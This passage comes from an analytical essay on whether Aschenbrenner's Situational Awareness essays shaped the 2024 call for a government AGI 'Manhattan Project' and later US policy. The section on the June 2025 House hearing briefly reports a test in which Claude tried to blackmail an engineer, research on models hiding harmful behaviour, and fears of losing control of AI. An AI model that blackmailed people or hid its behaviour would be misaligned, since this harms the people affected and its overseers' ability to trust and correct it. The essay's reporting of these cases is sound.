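People who worried about AGI could also draw on international models. In a statement to the Senate's AI Insight Forums, which Kuiken helped to set up, Omaar, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, discussed proposals based on CERN (the European physics laboratory) and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Manhattan Project comparison suited people who expected a contest, though by 2023 it had also become a common way to express alarm.

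The film *Oppenheimer*, about the physicist who ran the laboratory that designed the bomb, opened in July 2023. Its director, Christopher Nolan, was one of many people who had compared the invention of nuclear weapons with that of AI, according to Fortune (2023), but his comparison was not a proposal for a government programme. Scientific American's *Oppenheimer Offers Us a Fresh Warning of AI's Danger* used the story to argue for restraint, since the United States had ignored Oppenheimer's warnings and acted out of fear of its rivals. The film may have been a common cause of Aschenbrenner's essays and the commissioners' call for a Manhattan Project, because it drew public attention to the bomb's history in the year before the essays appeared.

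Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, made a military comparison in *Our Oppenheimer Moment*, a New York Times article (Karp, 2023). He wrote that an "arms race of a different kind" had begun and that America's adversaries would not pause to debate it. He criticised engineers who would write advertising software but not work for the Marines. He ended with Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt, so that historical detail was in circulation a year before Aschenbrenner used it in his essays.

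Karp quoted researchers who had seen "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4 to show how quickly AI was improving. But he asked for military software and closer cooperation between the government and technology companies, which he acknowledged would benefit Palantir. Helberg, who advised him, could have found support in Karp's argument for a wartime partnership with industry, but not for a government AGI programme.

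### The bodies led by Eric Schmidt

Official calls to beat China at AI predate the Situational Awareness essays. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. Its members told Congress in 2021 that "we must win the AI competition" with China (quoted in The Washington Times, 2021). They thought China could overtake the United States within a decade, and they wanted annual federal spending on non-defence AI research to reach $32 billion by 2026.

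In 2021, Schmidt's National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence described a race for AI, but it did not compare the effort to the Manhattan Project or make AGI the goal. The executive summary of its *Final Report* opens with the claim that "no comfortable historical reference" captures what AI means for national security, and adds that the race for AI is unlike the race to the moon. *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, a chapter of the same report, lists more general AI as one of five research frontiers, along with subjects such as teamwork between people and machines.

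Schmidt and Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's former executive director, founded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) to continue its work. Both submitted statements to the Senate's AI Insight Forums in the autumn of 2023. *Written Statement of Yll Bajraktari* asked again for the $32 billion and for a technology council in the White House. In *The AI-Enabled Future of U.S. National Security*, Schmidt expected models to become 1,000 to 10,000 times more powerful within a decade, and wanted research spending to match its Cold War share of the economy. Neither statement mentioned AGI or the Manhattan Project.

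About six months later, the Special Competitive Studies Project's (SCSP) *Vision for Competitiveness* (2024), a strategy modelled on a famous Cold War policy paper, included a section called "The Road to AGI". SCSP wrote that other nations would "undoubtedly strive to be the first to achieve it", and that the United States must "proactively shape, develop, and deploy AGI" by drawing on the strengths of the whole nation. In the same paragraph, SCSP gave examples of what the country had done by pooling its resources, beginning with the Manhattan Project.

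The strategy is dated May 2024 and cites the Senate working group's AI roadmap, released on 15 May, so it appeared at most 20 days before the essays. SCSP's staff could not have taken its argument from the essays. This is the best evidence that some people in Washington were moving towards Aschenbrenner's position independently of him.

SCSP's strategy also fits some features of the recommendation that the essays do not explain well. It describes AGI as having general abilities in virtually all tasks and knowledge "that exceeds all of humanity". Much like the Commission's definition, this combines breadth with superiority over people. SCSP's staff warned that discussion of AGI should not "predominantly focus on the risks", and the recommendation does not mention risks. They also wanted the government to act as a "guaranteed customer" for new technology and to find ways around the annual budget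 cycle, which is close to the reasoning behind multiyear contracts. But none of these matches involves an unusual phrase, and people who work on technology and defence might well arrive at all three ideas independently.

It is less clear how much the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) wanted to do about AGI. Its press release for the strategy called for national "moonshot" programmes in six technologies and listed AGI first, which sounds very like the Manhattan Project recommendation. But *Eric Schmidt's blueprint for US technology strategy*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a modest AGI plan. The government would identify and remove obstacles to American AGI, prepare schools and workers for disruption, fund work on reducing the risks, and coordinate with allies. The summary describes nothing like a crash programme, and it lists AGI alongside biotechnology, fusion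 energy and advanced manufacturing.

The same post compares SCSP's strategy with the essays. Its writer thought the essays were probably still quite influential, but that fairly mainstream discussions of technology and security "were moving in a similar direction already and independently". The dates support this view, although those discussions resembled the essays more in their general direction than in their conclusions.

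SCSP, which Kuiken later advised, is the strongest alternative to the essays as a source for the recommendation. Its staff noted that their priorities matched those in the roadmap that Schumer, Kuiken's former boss, had helped write. SCSP also kept returning to the subject. On 30 September 2024, 11 days before the Commission's report closed, Bajraktari published "The Artificial General Intelligence Presidency Is Coming" in Foreign Policy.

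The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025) did eventually call for AGI programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project, but by then the group's staff could have taken the idea from the Commission. Schmidt was not a reliable supporter either, since Fortune (2025) reported that he argued against such a project in March 2025.

### The draft order of July 2024

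Six weeks after the essays came out, the comparison appeared in a plan for a second Trump administration. According to The Washington Post's *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch 'Manhattan Projects' for Defense* (2024), allies of Donald Trump were drafting an executive order that would start a series of "Manhattan Projects" to develop military technology. The order would also require a review of "unnecessary and burdensome regulations" and set up "industry-led" agencies to evaluate AI models and protect them from foreign adversaries. Employees of the America First Policy Institute, a non-profit led by former Trump officials, had worked on the draft, though the institute said the draft was not its official position.

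The drafters had time to read the essays, but the essays appear to have had little influence on their plan. The drafters wanted several projects for military technology, fewer rules and a leading role for industry, whereas Aschenbrenner proposed a single, tightly secured project for superintelligence. The Washington Post's account mentions neither AGI nor Aschenbrenner. Both plans would protect AI from foreign spies, but this was a common concern.

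Karp's article is a better match, because he too wanted military AI, a closer partnership between the government and technology companies, and no pause in development. The Washington Post named Palantir among the defence companies likely to gain from greater military spending on AI. The similarity does not show that the drafters had read Karp either, because they could have heard the same argument from many people in the defence industry.

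The draft could still have been a source for the Commission. It had become public by 17 July, 86 days before the report's closing date, and it showed that people close to one of the two presidential candidates liked the comparison. A commissioner who wanted a proposal to survive the election had a reason to use the same language. But the draft applied the comparison to military technology. Even if Helberg helped to write it, which is possible, someone still had to apply the comparison to AGI.

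### What the Gladstone report implies

*America's Superintelligence Project*, which Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI published in April 2025, claims that Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years before the idea "hit the mainstream" with the essays. The Harrises wrote that they had spent the previous 12 months working out how such a project could succeed or fail, which would mean they started in about April 2024, some two months before the essays. If so, they were already taking the idea seriously before they could have read Aschenbrenner's case for it. But 12 months is a round figure, and if the work had taken ten, it would have begun in June 2024 and the essays could have prompted it.

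According to a footnote in the report, an employee of an AI lab took Jeremie Harris aside during a tour and asked him to recommend nationalising frontier AI research. The Harrises say that others were calling for this too, almost a year before the essays. That may be a slight overestimate, but the conversation took place while they were researching an earlier report, released in March 2024, so it came at least two months before the essays.

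This rules out the essays as the origin of the idea, but Aschenbrenner may still have helped spread it. By his own account, he was discussing The Project with friends in San Francisco at about that time. He may have passed the idea to some of the lab employees who wanted nationalisation, or picked it up from them.

Aschenbrenner remembers the idea surprising most of those friends, which is hard to reconcile with the Harrises' account that it was widely discussed. He and the Harrises may have known different people. Both accounts are also a little flattering to the people who gave them, since his makes him look original and theirs makes them look well informed. The Harrises also write in their report that only "a small number of people" saw the connection between AI and national security coming, and they include themselves from 2020. The idea was probably familiar to some lab employees and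 their contacts, and new to many others in the same city.

The Harrises' account of the mainstream is harder to assess. They were well placed to notice a change because they had spoken to dozens of congressional offices to learn which ideas lawmakers would consider. They also remembered that nationalisation would have been "an extreme measure, particularly at the time" of their earlier research. If nationalisation seemed extreme before March 2024 and the Commission could put a government AGI programme first in November, something had made the idea more acceptable in between, as one would expect if the essays had made it respectable.

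Other things happened in those months, however, including SCSP's strategy, OpenAI's first reasoning model and the presidential campaign. The sentence about the mainstream links to the essays and to Ivanka Trump's post about them. Her post shows that the essays had attracted a famous reader, but not that they had changed an official's mind. The Harrises were also writing five months after the Commission's recommendation had made the idea more prominent, so they may have credited the essays with some of the attention that the Commission had brought.

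Their testimony also suggests another route to the Commission. If the 12-month figure is accurate, the Harrises were starting to work on a national project at about the time Kuiken left the Senate, and they later discussed AI with congressional staff. People in Kuiken's former professional circle could have learned from them that some lab employees wanted the government to take over. It is unknown whether any of those people told the Commission.

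### How much the older sources explain

| Source | Date | What the proposed effort was for | The rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence | March 2021 | AI in general, with no comparison to the bomb | China |
| Foundation for American Innovation (Hammond) | May 2023 | Safety research, using very powerful government models | None |
| Karp | July 2023 | Military AI | Unnamed adversaries |
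| Special Competitive Studies Project | May 2024 | AGI and five other technologies | China and three other states |
| The Washington Post (draft order) | July 2024 | Military technology | Foreign adversaries |

The Commissioners could have picked up the Manhattan Project analogy from almost any politician, and the race with China had been official language since 2021. Without Aschenbrenner's essays, a Commission that wanted a large AI programme would still have been quite likely to justify it by the race and fairly likely to compare it with the Manhattan Project.

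The focus on AGI is harder to explain from these sources. Karp and the order called for military technology, and Hammond wanted to learn how to control advanced AI. Only SCSP's strategy treats AGI as something the United States must reach before its rivals, and even there it is one of six technologies. A commissioner who started from that strategy would have had to single out AGI, turn a plan for removing obstacles into a crash programme, and persuade colleagues to rank that programme above everything else in a report on China. The essays already focused on AGI and a crash programme to build it.

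The combination of AGI, a race and the Manhattan Project is not enough to identify Aschenbrenner as the source, because SCSP's staff had put all three within a few pages of each other before his essays came out. The three ideas also tend to occur together. A person who believes that AGI will decide the balance of power, and that China wants it, will naturally look for an example of the United States winning a race for a decisive technology. A match would be impressive if the three appeared independently, each in one technology policy paper in five, since only one paper in 125 would then contain them all.

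By the autumn, the comparison was hardly tied to any one person. In October, former deputy energy secretary Poneman (2024), in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*, wrote that "many are asking" whether the government needed a Manhattan Project for AI, either to advance the technology or to keep it safe, and he named AGI as the reason for the question. His October remark doesn't show what people were asking before June, and some of those asking had no doubt read Aschenbrenner. But a commissioner who heard the question that autumn could have answered yes without knowing who had raised it first.

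## Readers in Washington beyond the Commission

The Commission can only advise, so Aschenbrenner would have changed more by persuading a national security adviser or the chairman of a powerful committee than by persuading Kuiken or Helberg. An official discussing the essays in the summer of 2024 could also have passed them to a commissioner.

Most of the evidence about officials in Washington concerns whether they read or cited the essays, rather than whether the essays changed their views or decisions.

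### Ivanka Trump's post

The best-known reader with political connections was Ivanka Trump, who worked in the White House during her father's first term. *Panda vs. Eagle*, a newsletter article against racing China, reports that she reshared the essays on a Wednesday. *AI 83 The Mask Comes Off*, a weekly AI news round-up, mentioned her post the same week, so the date was 25 September 2024, 16 days before the Commission's closing date and 41 days before the presidential election.

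Ivanka Trump's post about the essays shows that they had reached readers well outside the AI industry by September. But she held no office at the time, and her recommendation did not commit anyone to a policy. It could have made the essays more respectable among Republicans, including any commissioner who hoped to work for her father, though it came very late to influence the Commission's report.

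*AI 83* also passed on what it called "a claim of confirmation" that Donald Trump had at least skimmed the essays. If he had, he saw the argument before he won the election, but it would still be unclear what he thought of it. People close to him were already drafting their order for military "Manhattan Projects" ten weeks before his daughter's post, so her post isn't needed to explain why they liked the comparison.

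### What officials have said

Fortune reported that national security officials passed the essays around, but it named none of them. The same article quotes Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI. After reading the essays, he had the sense that "some general or national security person" would read them and say that they required action. He did not say that he knew of anyone who had. He was also speaking in 2025, after the Commission had made its recommendation, and people tend to remember the predictions that came true.

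Aaronson also said in the interview that he feared people who wanted to speed up AI at all costs would use the essays, whether or not Aschenbrenner agreed with them. An official with that aim might cite Aschenbrenner often without having learned anything from him, so counting citations could exaggerate his influence.

Jake Sullivan's account is more useful because he was President Biden's national security adviser when the essays appeared. In the 2025 podcast interview *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, from The Cognitive Revolution, the host asked him what had informed his thinking, where people in Washington took their cues and whether "manifesto" documents had any effect. Sullivan listed the heads of the leading AI labs, technologists sceptical of AI, investors, academics and the government's own security agencies. He later added that demonstrations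 of AI systems had made an impression on him, but he did not name a document.

Nobody had asked Kuiken where he got his idea, but Sullivan's interviewer came close to asking about the essays. If there was a 50% chance that Sullivan would name a document that was important to him when asked that question, his not naming the essays halves the odds that they were important to him. He was answering several questions at once, so he could still have read them and not mentioned them.

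Sullivan's views are also fairly far from Aschenbrenner's. He thought the government should plan for the possibility of transformative AI within a couple of years, but did not think it was certain to arrive even by 2030. He said he had a hard time with the idea of AI improving itself until there was a "nation of geniuses in a data center", and Aschenbrenner's forecast of superintelligence depends on a very similar idea. Sullivan wanted the United States and China to compete hard within limits that would prevent a war, and called their competition a "chronic condition".

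Briefly's *Did America just lose the AI race to China?* reports that in 2022 Sullivan assembled officials from several agencies to work through how an AI arms race with China might go. The possibilities ranged from trade wars to real wars, and perhaps to the arrival of AGI. So some White House officials were considering AGI and a race with China together at least 17 months before Aschenbrenner published the essays.

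The Biden administration's main decision on AI and security in this period was a National Security Memorandum, which Sullivan launched at the National Defense University on 24 October 2024. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024), he thanked staff from the intelligence agencies, the Defense Department and the National Security Council for their work on it. The memorandum came out 142 days after the essays, but Biden had ordered it in October 2023, so the essays cannot explain why it exists. Sullivan later said its message was that the United States led in developing AI but was too slow to use it for national security. Aschenbrenner was much more worried about theft from the labs. He may have influenced particular passages, but finding out would require comparing drafts from before and after June 2024.

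### Summaries, citations and replies

Officials could learn the argument of the essays without reading them. On 23 June 2024, 19 days after the essays came out, Axios published a numbered list of their main claims. One was Aschenbrenner's warning about leaks to China, and the next was that superintelligence would be the country's most important defence project. Someone who read only this list could have learned his conclusion but little of his reasoning. That would explain why the Commission's recommendation has so little in common with the details of the essays, but not why the Commissioners left out security, since the list includes the leaks.

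The phrase "situational awareness" in a government or think-tank document is weak evidence that the essays were read there, because the phrase was already common. AI researchers were also already using it to mean a model's knowledge of its own circumstances. A November 2025 report on preparing for AI risks from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) used it in its ordinary sense, as the heading for one of three capacities the government needed. A citation of Aschenbrenner by name is much better evidence. *The Manhattan Trap* and *America's Superintelligence Project*, both published after the Commission's report, cite him by name.

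Several earlier readers took the essays seriously but rejected a large part of them. *Panda vs. Eagle* said the essays had taken "the AI policy bubble by storm" and accepted much of their analysis, but argued that China or Russia might attack first if either believed the United States was about to gain a decisive military advantage. *The AI guys meet national security*, from a foreign policy newsletter, called it overwhelmingly likely that Aschenbrenner was wrong about where AI would be by 2030, but still called the essays worth reading, and disturbing, as a guide to how part of the AI industry saw its place in the world.

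Trent Kannegieter published the most detailed early reply for security readers on 2 August 2024 in Lawfare, a publication on national security law. He wrote for "policymakers and researchers asked to assess the argument", so he evidently thought some policymakers were considering it. He objected that the 2027 date depended on several "leaps of faith". Aschenbrenner had compared GPT-4 to a bright high-school student, although it could not reliably multiply long numbers. He had assumed that models could reason, although the best scored 43 per cent on a set of abstract puzzles on which people averaged 84 per cent. He had also assumed that the labs would not run out of good training data and that researchers would stop models from inventing facts.

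Kannegieter cared about the date because leaders who believed that a contest for national survival would be over in three years could justify almost anything, including nationalising the labs and shutting out foreign researchers. He compared that belief with the domino theory, the fear that one country after another would fall to communism, which helped lead the United States into Vietnam. Even if AGI was coming, another ten years would leave time for safety research and building some trust with rivals.

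Kannegieter's technical objections look weaker now. OpenAI released its first reasoning model 41 days after his article. In November 2026, the New Yorker's Stephen Witt wrote that several of the 2024 predictions had come true: AI companies had become targets for Chinese spies, spending on AI infrastructure rivalled the defence budget, and AI outperformed people with PhDs at intellectual tasks (quoted in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, Varun, 2026). Aschenbrenner now expects "full-on superintelligence in 2028", according to *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026). Kannegieter's worry about policy still holds, because leaders can act recklessly to meet a deadline even if it is real.

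Because Aschenbrenner's forecasts were accurate, their influence is harder to detect. An official who came to agree with him after 2024 may simply have watched AI improve. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) scores his forecasts separately from his politics, and the same separation is useful here. If officials came to share his view of the technology but did not follow his advice, they may well have learned from the technology and given him little attention, though they could also have considered his advice and rejected it.

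| Reader | When | Highest level with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ivanka Trump | September 2024 | Read and recommended |
| Donald Trump | By September 2024 | Read in part, according to a second-hand claim |
| Unnamed security officials, in Fortune | By October 2025 | Read and passed on |
| Sullivan | 2024 | None |
| Kannegieter | August 2024 | Cited, in order to disagree |
| *The Manhattan Trap* and *America's Superintelligence Project* | 2025 | Cited |

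Nobody in the table is known to have changed a view or a decision because of the essays. This is only weak evidence against the essays' influence, because officials seldom explain in public why they changed their minds. The shortage of citations by serving officials is stronger evidence, since citations are public.

### The June 2025 House hearing

In June 2025 the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on why American AI must lead. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reported that members showed an understanding of AGI that would have been unthinkable months earlier. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, said he was working on a bill to require AGI to be aligned with human values. Jill Tokuda, citing a witness's testimony, called artificial superintelligence "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now".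 Dusty Johnson said the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members".

One member, Ritchie Torres, said that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably be the superpower of the century and set the rules for everyone else. He then asked Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, what he made of "the Manhattan Project framing". According to Zvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Clark accepted the comparison insofar as the work should happen in the United States, but rejected it because private companies were doing that work.

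Torres's view of superintelligence is very close to Aschenbrenner's. But he spoke of the Manhattan Project framing as something his listeners already knew, and he could easily have taken it from the Commission, which had put it at the top of a report to Congress seven months earlier. In that case, the essays would have influenced him only indirectly, and only if they had influenced the Commissioners.

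In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI employee, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes month by month how AI might take over AI research. In the scenario, China steals an American model, and in one of the two endings the AI systems kill everyone. Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May that he had read it. No official of similar rank seems to have said as much publicly about Aschenbrenner's essays. *AI 2027* came out too late to influence the Commission, but it was less than three months old when the House committee met.

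The members' questions give some idea of where each one came from:

- Neal Dunn asked about a test in which Anthropic's model Claude tried to blackmail an engineer, and about research on models that hide harmful behaviour. His questions came from Anthropic's published experiments.
- Nathaniel Moran asked about strategic surprise if AI systems began to do their own research. Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo both give this idea a central place, and people at the AI companies had been discussing it for years, so it does not favour any of them.
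- Tokuda asked whether a country could lose control of its AI and leave the whole world facing it. This is closer to *AI 2027* than to the essays, but Mark Beall, a witness, had just described a race of "humanity against time", and she was responding to him.
- Seth Moulton wanted an agreement like the Geneva Conventions to limit what adversaries did with AI. Aschenbrenner had dismissed the hope of an early treaty.

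The timing also counts against the essays as the main explanation. They had been public for more than a year, but the change happened over a few months, and DeepSeek's success, *AI 2027* and Claude's blackmail attempt were all recent. The essays might have had a delayed effect, through staff who read them in 2024 and wrote their members' questions in 2025, but if so, some of those staff should be able to confirm it.

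The companies could reach officials more directly. Clark told the committee that someone could build "powerful AI", as capable as a country of geniuses, by late 2026 or early 2027. That is close to Aschenbrenner's date for AGI, and members heard it from a senior figure at a company trying to build it. Security officials were also more likely to trust a former colleague such as Tarun Chhabra, who had coordinated technology policy on the National Security Council, than Aschenbrenner, an essayist in his early twenties. Chhabra spoke for Anthropic the following month on the Aspen Security Forum panel *Cracking the Code* (2025), beside a representative of OpenAI's government business.

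Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites’ Impunity* (2026) goes further and argues that Silicon Valley promotes the story of an existential battle with China to protect itself from regulation. Clark's testimony only partly fits this argument. He said that America must win, but he also asked for tighter export controls and a stronger federal capacity to test AI models, which would include Anthropic's.

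Zvi thought that most of the hearing consisted of familiar talk about democracy, authoritarianism and market share. Congress was also considering a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI at the time, which does not suggest that most members were alarmed. The companies and their newer models explain most of what was new in the questions, and *AI 2027* may explain some of it, which leaves little that only the essays could explain.

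### Securitisation

Aschenbrenner's critics have also accused him of a broader influence that does not depend on any one official. They say he helped turn AI into a question of national survival and so made a dangerous race more likely.

The charge draws on securitisation theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in a 1998 book. In their account, an issue becomes a security issue when someone with authority presents it as a threat to the survival of something people value, usually the state, and an audience accepts that the threat justifies extraordinary measures. The number of deaths does not determine which issues are treated this way. Many people would expect a country to bomb a neighbour whose missile killed five of its people, but nobody expects it to bomb a coal plant across the border that kills ten of them a year.

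In a 2023 doctoral thesis, Nathan Sears applied the theory to ten dangers to all humanity, including nuclear weapons, the ozone hole and AI. He found that governments failed to deal with such a danger when the great powers thought mainly about their own security and did not agree that everyone was under threat. Governments did better with the ozone hole, which the great powers came to see as a common danger.

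Gideon Futerman applied Sears's findings to the essays in the summer of 2024. He counted 31 uses of "national security" and six of "humanity", and found that Aschenbrenner wrote of an "existential race" with China more often than of AI as an existential risk. He rejected Aschenbrenner's claim to be describing what would happen anyway. He argued that if officials came to believe that superintelligence would decide their country's survival, they would race even if China did not, as American leaders had done over the missile gap. A treaty or a pause would then look like surrender to them, and they would fund a project too expensive for the companies, which would bring superintelligence sooner.

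Futerman also doubted that a long American lead would make anyone safer. He argued that a government that had built its lead out of fear of losing would find it very hard to stop and check its systems, and pointed out that the original Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb project had failed.

One step in this argument looks weaker now than it did in 2024. Futerman thought AGI might be too expensive to build without a huge government project, but private companies have since raised spending on AI infrastructure to roughly the size of the defence budget, so the race he feared did not need state funding.

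One reply to Futerman is that the rivalry predates the essays. In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence called for victory over China, and in October 2022, 20 months before the essays, the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Sears had already included AI in his study, and Futerman accepted that governments had long treated it as a means to national supremacy. The essays could still have extended this thinking from AI in general to superintelligence, and from export controls to a government crash programme.

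Futerman's word counts show that Aschenbrenner tried to securitise superintelligence, but under securitisation theory an attempt succeeds only if the people who matter accept it. Futerman was unsure whether they had, and noted that few people outside the AI safety community seemed to take Aschenbrenner seriously at that point. Sullivan, whose acceptance mattered as much as anyone's in 2024, said he felt less equipped to answer existential questions about AI than more immediate ones, such as cyber attacks and lost jobs. In the 2025 hearing, Torres came close to accepting Aschenbrenner's view, while Tokuda and Krishnamoorthi described AI itself as the danger, which was the alternative Futerman had wanted.

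More recent events fit part of the theory. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that because the administration treats American leadership in AI as vital to national security, it can oppose any slowdown as strategically dangerous. Futerman had predicted that this way of thinking would crowd out restraint. But the companies had their own reasons for opposing restraint, and an administration that disliked regulation could have reached the same position without the essays or the Commission.

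Showing that the essays changed officials' views would require evidence of what those officials thought before and after reading them. A strong example would be an official who favoured talks with China in early 2024 and then wrote to colleagues that summer that Aschenbrenner had shown why talks could not work. It would also help to know how many officials read the essays and still favoured talks.

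## Whether US policy moved towards a government AGI project

By December 2026, Congress had not established the AGI programme that the advisory report recommended in November 2024, and there was no public sign of an appropriation or a DX rating for it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were building the strongest models, much as they had been when Aschenbrenner wrote the essays. If the essays had changed US policy as well as the report, Congress or the White House would probably have moved towards a government project by then.

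### What happened to the recommendation

The missing DX rating is significant because the Secretary of Defense can already give a programme the rating, so an administration that liked the proposal could have carried out part of it without Congress. In February 2026 the Defense Department did threaten to use the Defense Production Act on Anthropic, but officials wanted the company to drop its limits on how the military could use its AI model, Claude.

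In July 2025 the department also signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI, mainly for AI agents that could do military and office tasks. These resemble the contracts with leading AI companies that the Commission had asked for, but the department was paying for tools based on models that the companies were building anyway.

Congress often takes more than two years to act on the Commission's advice, so two years of inaction is not a firm rejection. Kuiken told ChinaTalk that the Commission came up with the idea for the BIOSECURE Act, which limits federal business with certain Chinese biotechnology companies, and that Congress had not yet passed it. A version became law in the defence act for fiscal 2026, which the President signed on 18 December 2025. The same act included a version of another idea, screening American investment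 in China, which Kuiken traced to the Commission or to members of Congress.

The percentage of recommendations adopted would be hard to interpret, because Congress usually rewrites a proposal before passing it, and its members may have had the idea first. The Commission made 32 recommendations in 2024, 28 in 2025 and 30 in 2026, and nobody could expect Congress to turn most of them into law. But the AGI programme was first on the Commission's list, and its sponsor knew the defence bill as well as almost anyone in Washington. Congress set up a committee in the fiscal 2026 act, which was the first it could write from the start with the recommendation in hand.

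### The AGI steering committee

Section 1535 of the act required the Defense Department to create an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026, under the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must study the technologies that might lead to AGI, track the work of China and other rivals, and determine how the department would adopt and oversee such systems. Its report is due on 31 January 2027, and it closes at the end of 2027.

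Congress therefore accepted AGI as something the military should plan for, but not the Commission's view that the government should race to acquire it. Congress also asked about the risks, which the Commission's recommendation had left out. The committee's report could still propose a larger programme. Very few of the many committees that governments set up on new technologies lead to a crash programme, although Aschenbrenner might see a parallel with the one that followed Einstein's letter in 1939, two years before the full-scale bomb effort.

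### The Commission's reports of 2025 and 2026

The USCC soon turned to other proposals. In November 2025, the first recommendation on its list was to merge the offices that handle export controls and sanctions into one agency. None of its nine public key recommendations was for an AGI programme. The closest would have American companies rent out access to their advanced chips over the cloud instead of selling them abroad.

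Departures do not explain the change, because Kuiken and Sims, who had worked with Helberg on the AGI proposal, were still members after he left for the State Department.

The remaining key recommendation, the second of the ten, is classified. Its stated subject is "U.S.-China advanced technology competition", so the Commissioners could have repeated the AGI proposal in secret. ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, jokingly asked Kuiken whether it was another Manhattan Project. Kuiken referred him to the classified annex and then immediately brought up the previous year's AGI recommendation. Given his decades of experience with secrets, he was more likely changing the subject than hinting at the answer, and the recommendation could just as well concern chips or codebreaking.

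Schneider answered that the government had not needed to act, because "a few trillion dollars of global capitalism" had done the job. If the Commissioners agreed, they had a good reason to drop the proposal even if their views on AGI had not changed.

The 2025 recommendation most like the earlier call for an AGI project is about quantum computers. The Commissioners asked Congress to adopt a "Quantum First" goal for 2030, with "significant funding" and new laboratories, and Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) treated this as the report's main news. The Commissioners wrote that being first could have irreversible consequences. For the purposes of the recommendation, they presumed that China was racing to build a quantum computer able to break codes and was probably hiding its best work. Kuiken had made the same assumption about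 AI at a public event that May, saying "I assume that their best is behind the curtain" (The Washington Times, 2025).

The quantum goal has the same parts as the AGI recommendation: a race, a secretive rival, a lasting prize for the winner and a federal effort. The Commissioners put these together for quantum computing without any famous essay to prompt them. They also reused the contracting idea, asking for "binding multi-year procurement commitments" for products made with biotechnology. This suggests that much of the 2024 recommendation reflects how Kuiken and his colleagues think about technology in general, rather than the essays' influence. The evidence is weaker because the quantum goal came second, and by 2025 they could have been copying their own earlier work.

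By 2026 the Commission was worrying about a contest other than the race to AGI. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a March working paper, still gives the 2024 definition of AGI in its glossary, but its subject is Chinese open models, which anyone can download and run. These models need less computing power to deploy, so Chinese factories can adopt them widely and collect industrial data that American companies lack. *Two Loops* warns that China could gain an advantage this way even if the United States succeeded in limiting the chips available for training. Reaching AGI first would not remove that advantage, at least not directly.

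USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) followed on 18 November, with Kuiken now vice chair. It has a chapter on China's bid to control AI "from Wafer to Weights". Radio Free Asia's Chinese-language summary, *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), lists the AI proposals as security reviews and time-limited permits for Chinese open models in sensitive uses, and disclosure of where models come from. The summary mentions no AGI programme, and a journalist covering the AI proposals would probably have noticed if the Commissioners had revived their best-known one.

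One of the 2026 proposals would require companies exporting advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sale did not use up manufacturing capacity that Americans needed. Like the DX rating, this would give American buyers priority, but those buyers would be private companies, not a government programme.

### Programmes that borrowed the name

While the Commission was dropping the comparison, other people in Washington were using it more. In May 2025 Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, said at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that people in the city were calling AI a Manhattan Project-level effort. His remark is decent evidence of how officials talked, but three programmes are a better guide to what they did.

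Stargate is a venture to build data centres for OpenAI. President Trump announced it at the White House on 21 January 2025 with Altman, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment firm SoftBank. The partners said they intended to invest $500 billion over four years. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, compared its scale with the Manhattan Project's as a share of the economy. The comparison holds because $125 billion a year is about 0.4 per cent of American output, close to the Manhattan Project's share in its most expensive year.

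Aschenbrenner had imagined a joint venture between AI labs, cloud companies and the government, and Stargate is such a venture without the government. SoftBank took charge of financing and OpenAI of operations, and Trump offered to help with permits and electricity. The government got no ownership stake and no say over the models. Stargate also fits the plans that OpenAI was promoting before the recommendation.

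The Energy Department, which inherited the Manhattan Project's laboratories, has been the keenest to use the project's name. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said at Oak Ridge in February 2025 that the country was at the start of "Manhattan Project 2", and his department later announced on social media that AI was the next Manhattan Project. In practice, the department offered companies land. In July 2025 it chose four federal sites, including Oak Ridge, where they could build data centres and power plants at their own expense.

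The Genesis Mission has a better claim to being a government AGI project. Trump's executive order of 24 November 2025 described a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" and put the Energy Department in charge. The department has to connect its supercomputers and scientific data in a single secure platform, train AI models for science on them, and use AI agents to plan experiments and test hypotheses. The order gave officials 60 days to list at least 20 scientific problems and 270 days to show the platform working on one of them. The goal is to double the productivity of American research within a decade.

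This is a government AI project, with government machines, data and security rules. But its purpose is to speed up research in fields such as fusion, materials and biotechnology, and the order does not mention AGI. Its budget is far smaller than anything in the essays. The order provided no money, though Congress had set aside $150 million for related work earlier in 2025, and the department announced $320 million of investments in December. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed agreements to take part, so the government was partly relying on models it did not control.

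| Programme | Purpose | Money | Who controls it | Resemblance to The Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
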